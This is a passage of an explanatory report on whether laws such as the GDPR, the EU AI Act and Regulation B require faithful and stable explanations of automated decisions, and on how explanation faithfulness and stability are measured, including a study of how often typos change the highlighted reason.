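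The start date of Article 86 is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an unofficial copy of the text, gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus does not list the article among the parts it postpones. Obligations that the amendments leave unchanged keep their original dates, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

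The Article 86 right to an explanation can be read as already existing, because Annex III lists the systems and Article 86 refers to that list. It can also be read as not yet applying, because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules start. The exemption for older systems supports the second reading, since it covers almost the whole Act and not just the postponed chapters. Someone refused a loan in December 2026 would have a stronger claim under Article 15 of the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it may remain secondary to the GDPR, according to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

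### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled applicants who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires that statement to give the principal reasons. The lender can send them at once or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach the passing score is not enough.

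Of these texts, the official commentary on the regulation most plainly requires faithfulness. The reasons in an adverse action notice must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender using a scoring system may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if its relevance will puzzle the applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, likewise read the regulation and the purposes of the law behind it as requiring faithful explanations.

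The commentary does not fix how a lender should pick the principal reasons. One method that it accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who just passed. Another uses the average of all applicants. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant the following points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
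|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 38 | 18 | 40 | 20 |
| Share of available credit in use | 15 | 29 | 14 | 37 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 14 | 4 | 22 | 12 |

Payment history is the main reason under the first method, and credit use under the second. Both reasons accurately explain the applicant's score, but each method compares the applicant with different people.

The same happens with more complex models. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses simulated credit data to follow an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad group who had narrowly passed, late payment was the main reason for the low score. The main reason became credit use when the comparison was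 with people who had passed despite payment records closer to the applicant's, and who used 27% of their credit on average. The applicant's record and the model were the same in both comparisons. The commentary allows other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, so a lender could not assume that the narrower comparison would be acceptable.

Regulation B therefore requires faithful reasons but allows the leading reason to vary. The variation also matters less in a notice than on a clerk's screen, because a notice can list several reasons. The rule sets no fixed number, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help, and many lenders give up to four. In the scorecard example, a notice with two reasons would list the same two factors under either method.

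The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars, both of which concern faithfulness. In the first, from 2022, the bureau took the position that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by saying its algorithm is too complex to understand. In the second, from 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on a sample form if that item does not accurately reflect the real reason. The circulars explain how the bureau reads the law but create no duties of their own. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B and would remain without them. The bureau can withdraw circulars quickly, and it dropped 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025, so a lender should check that a circular still stands before relying on it.

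Banks also have supervisory guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the document that later guidance followed. It asked banks to document models well enough for an outsider to understand them, and to have each model challenged by competent people with no stake in it. It also recommended changing inputs slightly and checking the outputs, because an unexpectedly large change in outputs can indicate an unstable model.

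That is close to a stability test, but it tests the model's output, not the reasons for it. An encoder classifier would pass if its label stayed the same while its highlighted word changed. A bank could also treat the explanation method as a model, so that the same test covers the explanations. This is reasonable for LIME, which works by fitting a model. However, supervisory guidance does not have the force of law, so a bank that doesn't do this breaks no rule.

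The position in December 2026 looks like this:

| Text | Status | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | In force | Required, after the 2025 ruling | Not mentioned |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Implied by the right to contest | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 13 | From December 2027 for Annex III systems | Implied | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Dated August 2026, but current reach unclear | Implied by "meaningful" | Not mentioned |
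| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | In force | Required | Not mentioned |
| Consumer bureau circulars | Not binding | Required | Not mentioned |
| 2011 model-risk guidance | Not binding | Not mentioned | Of outputs only |

### Does the AI Act require "consistent and auditable" explanations?

Zhang and colleagues write that under the AI Act, high-risk systems must provide explanations that are "consistent and auditable". They cite the Act as a whole but no particular article. They conclude that encoder classifiers, whose top word changed in nearly half of the test cases, may not meet the requirement.

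No article of the EU AI Act requires explanations to be consistent or auditable. Article 86 requires explanations to be clear and meaningful, and Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for their output to be interpreted. Article 15 requires consistency, but of high-risk systems, which must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects. Article 12 comes closest to requiring auditability, since systems must record events automatically so that others can trace how they functioned. Zhang and colleagues seem to have applied these ideas to explanations. They also present the requirement as a current duty, although even on their reading it would mostly begin in December 2027.

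A lawyer could still argue that the law implicitly requires stable explanations, perhaps most intuitively on the ground of equal treatment. If a bank refuses loans to two people with practically the same record, but tells one to reduce her debts and the other to wait until his credit history is longer, it has given them different advice for no good reason. But discrimination law is mainly about how decisions treat protected groups, and here both people received the same decision. Unstable explanations would become a discrimination problem if, for example, women systematically received less useful explanations than men.

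Record-keeping rules give less support for requiring stable explanations. Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs, and Regulation B requires lenders to keep applications and the reasons they gave, in most consumer cases for 25 months. A company can comply by storing each explanation as given, even if the next explanation of the same case would differ.

Article 15 offers a better textual argument. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that come from interaction with people, such as a clerk's typo. The Act's definition of an AI system lists "content" as a possible output. A written reason is content, so a system whose reasons change with every typo is arguably not robust. The argument works best for self-explanations, where the model that makes the decision also writes the reason. It is weaker if the bank runs a separate attribution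 tool, which may not be part of the system. Article 15 also requires only an appropriate level of robustness, and a provider would reply that this refers to how well the system performs its task.

The right to contest a decision is the most practical argument for stable explanations. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Suppose a bank refuses an application and tells the applicant that the reason was her high credit use. She gathers statements to show that the figure is out of date, and corrects a misspelt employer's name on the same form. The bank runs the application again and refuses it again, this time because of her payment history. Each time she answers one reason, she could be given another.

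The bank could reply that a more complete explanation would solve the problem. Article 86 refers to the main elements of a decision, in the plural, and Regulation B forbids leaving out a principal reason. If credit use and payment history counted about equally, a notice naming only one of them was inadequate even if it would never have changed. A fuller notice works when a trivial edit only reverses two close factors, because a bank that names both can correct the typo and still give the applicant the same reasons. But if the edit brings entirely new factors into the list, she cannot know what to prepare for.

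## How are the accuracy and the stability of an explanation measured?

Before a bank can name two close factors in a notice, it needs to establish by measurement that they are close and that both lowered the applicant's score. A tester measures faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. To measure stability, the tester also changes the input, but compares the new explanation with the old one.

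Researchers can also compare the words a model highlights with the words an expert thinks matter, but a close match shows only that the highlights are plausible, because the model may have reached the same answer in another way. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets for this comparison, including film reviews and reports of medical trials. People had marked the passages that supported the right answer, so researchers can count how many words a model's highlights share with them. *ERASER* also proposed separate scores for faithfulness, and described the best way to measure it as an open question.

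### Removing the highlighted words, or everything else

Their two scores use the model's confidence in its original label:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the highlighted words alone

A high comprehensiveness score means the model's prediction depended on the highlighted words, and a low sufficiency score means those words were nearly enough by themselves to produce it. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because the score measures how much confidence the model loses when given only those words, so a lower score is better.

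Suppose the screen in the payment example highlights "urgent" and "new". The model's confidence in the flag is 0.90 on the full line, 0.40 without the two words and 0.84 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. The flag depends heavily on these words, and they are almost enough to produce it on their own. If the screen highlighted only "urgent", comprehensiveness would be 0.20, the same as that word's leave-one-out score.

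Both scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many words the screen highlights. Highlighting the whole record gives a perfect sufficiency score of 0 but wouldn't help a clerk. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average the scores over highlights of several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. It also helps to compare the scores with those for randomly chosen words, as Papenmeier and colleagues did with their tweet classifiers.

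Both tests feed the model strange text. "Urgent new" is not a payment request, and the training data may have contained nothing like it, so the model's confidence of 0.84 could partly reflect how it handles fragments. Replacing the missing words with neutral ones avoids fragments, but somebody has to decide which words are neutral.

### Do the scores predict the model's response?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which words are highlighted. They would be the same if the method had given "urgent" a score of 0.90 and "new" a score of 0.01. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced a measure called infidelity that tests the scores themselves. For words, it works like this:

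infidelity = average of (sum of the removed words' scores − actual fall in confidence)²

The tester removes some words and adds up their scores to get the fall in confidence implied by the explanation. The difference between this and the actual fall is squared, so that large errors count for more, and then averaged over many removals. A lower average means a more accurate explanation. The general formula also covers other changes, such as lowering an income figure, by multiplying each factor's score by the size of its change.

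The leave-one-out and SHAP scores for "urgent" and "new" give different predictions:

| Words removed | Actual fall | Fall implied by leave-one-out | Fall implied by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.255 |
| new | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.245 |
| both | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

If the tester only removes one word at a time, leave-one-out has an infidelity of zero and SHAP has about 0.003. If the tester only removes both words together, SHAP has zero and leave-one-out has about 0.012. When all three removals count equally, SHAP has the lower infidelity, at 0.002 compared with 0.004 for leave-one-out.

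The pattern extends beyond this example. Yeh and colleagues proved that leave-one-out scores give the lowest possible infidelity when the test removes one feature at a time. They also proved that Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, give the lowest possible infidelity under a particular weighting of all the groups of features that a tester could remove. Customers therefore learn very little from a supplier's claim of low infidelity unless the supplier also says which removals it tested. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

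### When the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each favour a different explanation of the same output. They constructed a small model with four features and three explanations that rank the features differently. The table gives their results, rescaled so that the model's confidence on the full input is 1:

| Two top-ranked features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
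|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The first explanation scores best on infidelity, the second on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. Any two of these measures rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders.

The third row shows how this can happen. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the model's confidence by 0.10, and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 0.05. Both look minor in this infidelity test because it removes one feature at a time. But removing both lowers confidence by 0.95, because each can partly substitute for the other. The model is otherwise well behaved, since adding a feature never lowers its confidence. The example proves that such reversals are possible, but not how often they occur in a real credit or compliance model.

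According to Shanklin and colleagues, the measures give different results because a highlight can be read in more than one way. Highlighting "urgent" and "new" could mean that the model would not have raised the flag without these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words alone were enough to raise it, which sufficiency tests. Either claim can be true while the other is false, so the company has to decide what its readers will take the highlight to mean. Comprehensiveness better suits a vendor who wants the payment released, because the vendor needs to know what the flag depends on.

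The paper applies this reasoning to a procedure for choosing the reasons in an adverse action notice. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed the procedure, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure compares a refused applicant with an approved reference profile, uses SHAP's rule to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues note that the consumer bureau withdrew its two circulars on adverse action notices in 2025, but Regulation B's rules on the notices still apply.

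They find good grounds for using an applicant who only just qualified as the reference, which the procedure allows. A notice explains why the bank refused an application instead of approving it, and one of the example methods in the regulation's commentary also compares the refused applicant with people who only just qualified. However, the bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a much stronger applicant, whose value on every factor was at the favourable 75th percentile.

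The way the procedure divides joint effects is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. SHAP splits the 4 points equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each. A notice that gives the two largest reasons would name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

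Ranking factors by what each would change on its own has the same weakness as leave-one-out, because if either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place and both appear to have no effect. The regulation does not specify how a lender should divide joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the bank needs to justify this part of its procedure on grounds other than its mathematics.

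### Can an observer use the reason to predict the next answer?

A written reason doesn't score the words in a record, so researchers can't test it by deleting the influential words or adding up the scores. For example, "Flagged because the vendor wants a fast transfer to an unfamiliar account" may not contain any of the words that influenced the model. Researchers can instead test whether the reason helps someone predict what the model will do with a similar case. If this reason is faithful, the flag should disappear when the same vendor asks for a fast transfer to a familiar account.

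Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a counterfactual test for self-explanations. Their test has four steps:

1. A language model answers a question about a record, such as whether an employee is likely to leave, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar record that differs in one or two fields, for example overtime and commuting distance.
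3. A second language model, the observer, sees the first answer and predicts the answer for the similar record. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the question about the similar record, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The basic score is the observer's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them. An observer who is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide this gain by the largest gain possible:

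normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 and the normalised gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25, which means the observer makes a quarter fewer mistakes. A normalised gain of 1 means the observer predicts every answer correctly with the explanations, 0 means the explanations make no difference, and a negative value means they mislead the observer.

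The result depends heavily on which similar records are used. Earlier researchers often created them by inserting random words or changing one concept at a time. Random words can produce text that nobody would write, and single changes cannot test whether an explanation captures how several factors work together. If the records differ too much, the observer also needs to know what the model treats as true about the world. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more, and the next question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't help an observer who doesn't know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

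Mayne and colleagues therefore took their similar records from real data, using 7,000 pairs from seven datasets on subjects including employee turnover, income and bank marketing. They averaged the results over five observers. All 18 models they tested had a positive score.

Older tests mostly looked for visible reasoning errors or for answers that a planted hint had swayed. Stronger models make fewer such mistakes, so those tests detect less, whereas a test based on prediction still gives a usable score. But the prediction test measures whether explanations are informative on average, not whether the one the clerk is reading is faithful. It also treats the model as a black box, so a reason that describes a rule the model merely tends to follow could score well even if the model computed its answer another way.

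### The payment record after the typo

None of these measures would show that the clerk's correction changed the highlight. For that, the company has to compare the explanations from before and after. Suppose that the model still flags the payment after the correction, again with a confidence of 0.90, and that the leave-one-out scores change as follows:

| Word | Score before | Score after | Change |
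|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| new | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| payment | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The simplest stability measure is the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the top-ranked word or factor changes:

flip rate = cases with a new top factor ÷ all cases tested

This record counts as a flip because the top word changes from "urgent" to "new". Zhang and colleagues use the flip rate as their main measure because a typical screen draws attention to the top word. They break ties for the top word the same way every time, such as by taking the leftmost, so that an arbitrary choice doesn't count as a change. Their formula identifies the top word by its position in the text. This works when a typist swaps two letters, but if an edit deletes or moves words, the tester also needs a rule for matching words between the two versions.

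The flip rate counts every change in the top-ranked feature equally, whether that feature had led by 0.01 or 0.50. It also doesn't count changes below first place, which matter for an adverse action notice that lists four reasons.

Top-k overlap covers the rest of the list. It is the number of factors that two top-k lists share, divided by the number that appear in either:

top-k overlap = factors in both lists ÷ factors in at least one list

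Here the top three words are the same before and after, so the top-3 overlap is 3 ÷ 3 = 1, the maximum. The overlap falls quickly when a factor is replaced. If one of five factors is replaced, the two lists contain six different factors and share four of them, so the overlap is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

Top-k overlap does not depend on the order of the words in each list, so it does not reflect the one change that the clerk can see. It is also hard to compare across texts of different lengths. Two lists of five words from a seven-word payment request must share at least three, so the overlap cannot fall below 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. For a long personnel file, it can fall to zero.

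### Measuring the size of the change

Other measures use the scores instead of the ranking. They treat each explanation as a list of numbers and calculate the distance between two lists by squaring the changes, adding them up and taking the square root. For the payment record, this is √(0.02² + 0.01² + 0²), or about 0.022. Yeh and colleagues define maximum sensitivity as the largest such distance over all the inputs within a chosen range of the original:

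maximum sensitivity = largest distance between the original explanation and a nearby input's explanation

In practice, the tester tries a sample of nearby inputs and takes the worst result.

The local Lipschitz measure, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced for explanations, also takes into account how much the input changed:

local Lipschitz measure = largest value of (distance between explanations ÷ distance between inputs)

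A large change in the explanation is more worrying if the change in the input was tiny, so stability can be measured by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input. But there is no obvious way to measure the distance between a sentence with a typo and the same sentence without it. Changes in numerical data can be measured, but the result depends on the units. Suppose a clerk rounds an applicant's monthly income from €3,020 to €3,000, and the explanation moves by 0.02. The ratio is 0.001 if the company records income in euros and 1 if it records income in thousands of euros. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) avoids this dependence on units by using proportional changes for both the inputs and the explanations.

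Both measures report the worst case, which is appropriate if someone may be searching for an edit that changes the explanation. For routine noise, the average may be more informative. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an Explanation Reliability Index that averages the distance over ordinary variations and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

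reliability index = 1 ÷ (1 + average distance between explanations)

With a distance of 0.022, the payment record would score 0.98. This is weak evidence of stability, because leave-one-out scores are differences between confidences and usually small, so the index would stay close to 1 for most edits. The index works better for comparing methods whose scores share a scale. Sengupta and colleagues also apply it to changes other than typos, such as retraining the model or adding a duplicate field. For instance, recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not make temperature look less important.

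### Giving the top factors more weight

In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) designed the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) to give higher-ranked factors more weight, because a business reader cares more about the first reason than the fifteenth. A factor's weight is inversely proportional to its rank in the original explanation, so the second factor counts half as much as the first and the third a third as much.

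CIES = 1 − (average weighted change ÷ weighted size of the original explanation)

If the result is negative, the score is set at 0. A score of 1 means that no factor's score changed at all. For three words, the weights are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 2, and each is a number of elevenths because they have to add up to 1. The elevenths cancel in the division, so the arithmetic for the payment record is short:

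| Word | Weight | Weight × change | Weight × original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | 6 | 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 | 6 × 0.20 = 1.20 |
| new | 3 | 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 | 3 × 0.19 = 0.57 |
| payment | 2 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 |
| Total | 11 | 0.15 | 1.93 |

CIES is therefore 1 − 0.15 ÷ 1.93, or about 0.92. This is a simplified use of the index. Văduva and colleagues developed it for data fields and averaged the change over 20 copies of each record, with random errors of around 3% added to the numbers.

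A CIES score above 0.8 counts as high credibility. The payment record is well above that threshold, even though the clerk now sees a different word, because CIES measures how much the words' scores changed, and they барely changed. When the top two words have nearly equal scores, a small change is enough to switch their order.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose another edit halves all three scores, perhaps because it adds details that also point to fraud, so that the model relies less on each of these words. The clerk would see the same highlight as before, but CIES would fall to 0.50:

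| Measure | Typo corrected | All scores halved |
|---|---|---|
| Top word flips | Yes | No |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Distance between explanations | 0.022 | 0.14 |
| CIES | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Which edit did more damage depends on whether the damage is measured by flip rate or CIES. The flip rate is closer to what the user experiences when a screen shows one word, while CIES is more useful when the screen shows percentages, like the insurer's breakdown of a premium. A company that publishes only one of them could make the same system look fragile or stable, depending on which it chooses.

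Another weakness of CIES is that it takes its weights only from the original explanation. With 20 factors, the top factor counts 20 times as much as the last. If noise lifts the last factor to first place, the reader sees a new main reason, but the index gives that factor's rise the smallest weight. The weighting does prevent one unstable minor factor from dominating the result, as it can with the Lipschitz measure. Văduva and colleagues found that such factors made several common credit and staffing models look far less stable on the Lipschitz measure.

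Measured stability also depends on the kind of noise used in the test. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites an experiment in which shuffling the values in a dataset disturbed SHAP's explanations more than the other kinds of noise tested, though results varied between datasets. A stability figure is hard to interpret unless the tester reports the type and amount of noise.

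A supplier may also use "stability" in another sense. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) calls an explanation stable if the model's prediction rarely changes when a few extra features are added to the highlighted ones. This is closer to sufficiency, because it tests whether the highlighted features support the prediction. In one of the paper's examples, LIME and SHAP produce similar highlights that differ greatly in this kind of stability.

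### Counting only cases where the decision held

If correcting the typo had cleared the payment, the reason should have changed too, since "urgent" would not be a sensible reason for clearing it. Leave-one-out scores would also not be comparable, because they would measure confidence in "flag" before the edit and in "clear" after it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate the flip rate on only the cases where the model's label stayed the same.

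Suppose a company adds noise to 200 records. The label changes in 20 records, and 18 of those also get a new top word. The top word also changes in 36 of the 180 records that keep their label. The flip rate is 54 ÷ 200, or 27%, across all records, and 36 ÷ 180, or 20%, across those that keep their label. The second rate is the better measure of unstable explanations because the first also includes records where the decision itself changed.

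The second figure can still mislead when a company compares two models. If a model's labels change easily, the count excludes its most fragile cases, so its remaining explanations may look better than they should. Publishing both figures, along with the share of labels that changed, prevents this.

### Should a justified change count as instability?

A model may reach the same label in different ways. Agarwal and colleagues object that the usual stability measures assume a model behaves the same way on similar inputs. If it doesn't, a faithful explanation ought to change. They propose dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representation of the input, or by the change in its output scores. An explanation is then rated unstable if it changes a lot while the model's behavior barely changes, but not if the two change together. A company with black-box access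 cannot see the internal representation, but it may be able to use the output scores.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues similarly argue in *Rethinking Robustness* (December 2025) that standard robustness scores penalise an attribution method for correctly reporting changes in the model. Inputs that look alike to a person may be quite different to the model. When they added slight random noise to copies of an image, the model misclassified about half of them, and a little more noise raised this to 85%.

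Their alternative compares explanations only for inputs that are close to the original and get a similar raw score from the model for the predicted class. They trained a separate image generator for each picture to produce these inputs. They tested the measure on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, using one well-trained model and one deliberately undertrained model for each dataset. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both models, while an existing sensitivity measure ranked them differently for the two models.

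This supports their claim that the standard scores partly reflect the quality of the model. It does not show that the new ranking is correct, because a measure can be consistently wrong. Their condition was also loose, since it let the raw score differ by up to 5 points. If the scores for the other classes stay the same, a 5-point drop takes the model's confidence from 0.999 to about 0.87. They also did not test text or business records, where suitable variations are harder to generate.

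A model can also produce similar outputs through different reasoning. In the payment example, the model's confidence is 0.90 before and after the correction, so even this measure would count the new scores as instability, although both highlights may be faithful.

Whether a stability measure should count justified changes depends on what the company wants to fix. Văduva and colleagues argue that a manager who gets inconsistent reasons will distrust the system whatever the cause, so a warning for users should cover every change. But to repair the problem, a company has to know whether the change came from the model or the explanation method, because replacing LIME with SHAP won't help if the model itself reacts to typos.

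### Why one property cannot stand in for the other

Faithfulness measures compare an explanation with the model, while stability measures compare two explanations with each other. Stability measures use the model's output only to exclude cases where the decision changed or to judge how much the explanation should have changed. None of them tests whether either explanation was right. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes, whatever the input, gets the best possible sensitivity score. It would also have a flip rate of zero, even if the model did not use the factor named in the explanation.

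Accuracy and stability also need different evidence. An auditor who finds both versions of the payment record in the log can see, without access to the model, that the label stayed the same and the top word changed. To find out whether "urgent" or "new" caused the flag, the auditor has to run the model again with those words removed.

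## How often does a typo change the reason shown?

Correcting one typo in the payment record moved the highlight but left the flag in place, which could be a rare case. Zhang and colleagues ran 64,800 trials to find out how common such changes are. They work for Workday, which sells HR and finance software, and published the study in July 2026 in the industry track of a computational linguistics conference.

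The researchers took 200 texts from each of three public datasets: SST-2 (short snippets of film reviews), AG News (news items on four topics) and IMDB (full-length film reviews). Six models labelled each text, and the researchers used leave-one-out to find the word that mattered most to each label. They then edited the texts, repeated both steps and counted how often the top word changed.

They used six kinds of edit. Two imitate typing errors by swapping neighbouring characters or deleting characters. Three change whole words by replacing them with synonyms, deleting them at random or shuffling them with their neighbours. The sixth, back-translation, paraphrases the text by machine-translating it into German and back. They applied each kind at three strengths, which for the first five meant altering 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words.

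| Model | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (encoder) | 41.3% | 42.2% | 59.0% | 47.5% |
| RoBERTa (encoder) | 28.2% | 50.4% | 60.7% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 7B (decoder) | 14.8% | 12.7% | 16.8% | 14.7% |
| Llama 8B (decoder) | 14.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 14B (decoder) | 14.6% | 5.1% | 15.9% | 11.9% |
| Llama 70B (decoder) | 10.2% | 3.1% | 11.5% | 8.3% |

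The top word changed in 47.0% of cases for the encoders and 12.5% for the decoder LLMs. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because they match what 3,600 unrelated cases per model and dataset would give, but those cases were 200 texts, each edited 18 times. The gap between the two families is still far too wide for larger margins to explain.

Encoders did worst on the long IMDB reviews. Zhang and colleagues suggest that encoders spread importance over more words when a text is longer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that word rankings based on estimated Shapley values also became less stable as texts got longer, with a marked decline even at 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the Workday study, though, longer texts also received more errors, because a 5% error rate means five wrong characters in a 100-character snippet and 50 in a 1,000-character review.

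### Typos, deletions and paraphrases

The averages hide large differences between kinds of noise:

| Noise | Encoders | Decoder LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Random words deleted | 83.4% | 19.8% |
| Nearby words reordered | 69.2% | 22.1% |
| Characters swapped or deleted (estimate) | 62% | 14–17% |
| Synonyms or back-translation | about 3% | about 2% |

The row for typing errors is an estimate because the paper reports only that they caused 72% to 74% fewer flips in decoders than in encoders. If the encoders' 47.0% is an equally weighted average of all six kinds of change, the six rates add up to 282 points. Word deletion, reordering, synonyms and back-translation account for about 158, which leaves about 124 for the two kinds of typing error, or 62% each. The same calculation gives 14% for decoders, while applying the reported reduction to the encoders' 62% gives 16% to 17%.

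These rates are for text with many more errors than the one misspelling the clerk corrected. The payment line has 45 characters, so it would get two errors at the mildest setting and nine at the strongest. A review of 1,000 characters would get between 50 and 200. None of the published rates is for a single typo, and the rate for one typo in a long record is probably lower.

Studies also use the word "typo" for different edits, so their results may not be comparable. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool with a standard catalogue of 68 edits, created partly to address this problem. One edit imitates keyboard slips, common misspellings and missed spaces, which is closer to what clerks do than changing characters at random. In a small test built on six texts, Tran had a language model judge whether edited texts kept their meaning. Every formatting edit passed, but only 74% of the word-level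 edits did.

That matters most for random word deletion, which can remove the "not" from a review. Deletion also forces some flips, because deleting 5% to 20% of the words removes the top word itself in roughly one case in ten, and another word has to take its place. These forced flips could account for about half of the decoders' 19.8%.

On short texts, by contrast, some of the word-level edits may have changed nothing. The paper's formula rounds down the number of words to change, so a text of fewer than 20 words would not change at the mildest setting. The seven-word payment line would change only at the strongest setting. If the researchers applied the formula literally, this helps explain the encoders' lower flip rates on SST-2.

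A company's own records may also contain a different mix of noise. Without synonyms and back-translation, the average flip rate would rise from 47% to about 69% for encoders and from 12.5% to about 18% for decoders.

### The label stayed and the word moved

Zhang and colleagues repeated the count using only the cases where the label stayed the same, and compared the five top-ranked words before and after each edit:

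| Model | Label unchanged | Flip rate when label unchanged | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.2% | 47.1% | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa | 100.0% | 46.5% | 0.60 |
| Qwen 7B | 96.1% | 12.5% | 0.85 |
| Llama 8B | 96.3% | 13.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen 14B | 96.8% | 10.5% | 0.87 |
| Llama 70B | 98.5% | 7.5% | 0.89 |

The encoders almost never changed their label, so leaving out the few cases where they did makes hardly any difference. The paper calls this combination of stable labels and changing reasons an "Inconsistency Paradox". A company that tested only whether typos changed its encoder's decisions would see nearly perfect results and would not learn that the highlighted reasons change.

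The encoders look less erratic when measured by top-5 overlap. Their average was about 0.61, which means the lists usually kept three or four of their five words. Many flips must therefore have happened because words already near the top changed order. A screen showing five words would still change for many encoder cases, but a reader would recognise most of the list.

The researchers then checked whether the encoders' instability came from the leave-one-out method. In 180 cases with BERT on SST-2, the top word changed 74.4% of the time with LIME and 58.9% with leave-one-out. They conclude that the instability isn't specific to one method. That is reasonable for BERT, but they didn't test a decoder, so we don't know whether decoders would still be more stable than encoders under LIME.

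The 74.4% figure also needs a baseline, because some of it would probably have appeared if the researchers had run LIME twice on the same unedited text. LIME works from random samples, and the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists repeated runs among the things that can change its explanations considerably. Leave-one-out has no such randomness as long as the model stays the same, but suppliers retrain their models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives preliminary evidence that retraining can change how words rank in importance. When a model was trained five times on SST-2 with different random starts, 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs had an unstable order of importance, measured by attention weights, even though the text was unedited.

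The leave-one-out figure in this check is also higher than BERT's 41.3% on SST-2 in the main experiment. According to the paper, this is because the 180 cases did not cover the full range of noise. Leaving out synonyms and back-translation would be enough to raise the main figure to roughly 60%, which again shows how much a flip rate depends on the noise used.

### What fewer flips cost

Zhang and colleagues turn their results into three tiers for companies choosing a model:

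| Tier | Suggested use | Flip rate | Cost relative to BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders | Real-time output, for information only | 47.0% | 1 |
| Decoders with 7–8 billion parameters | Customer-facing explanations | 14.9% | 64 |
| Decoder with 70 billion parameters | Audit and compliance | 8.3% | 636 |

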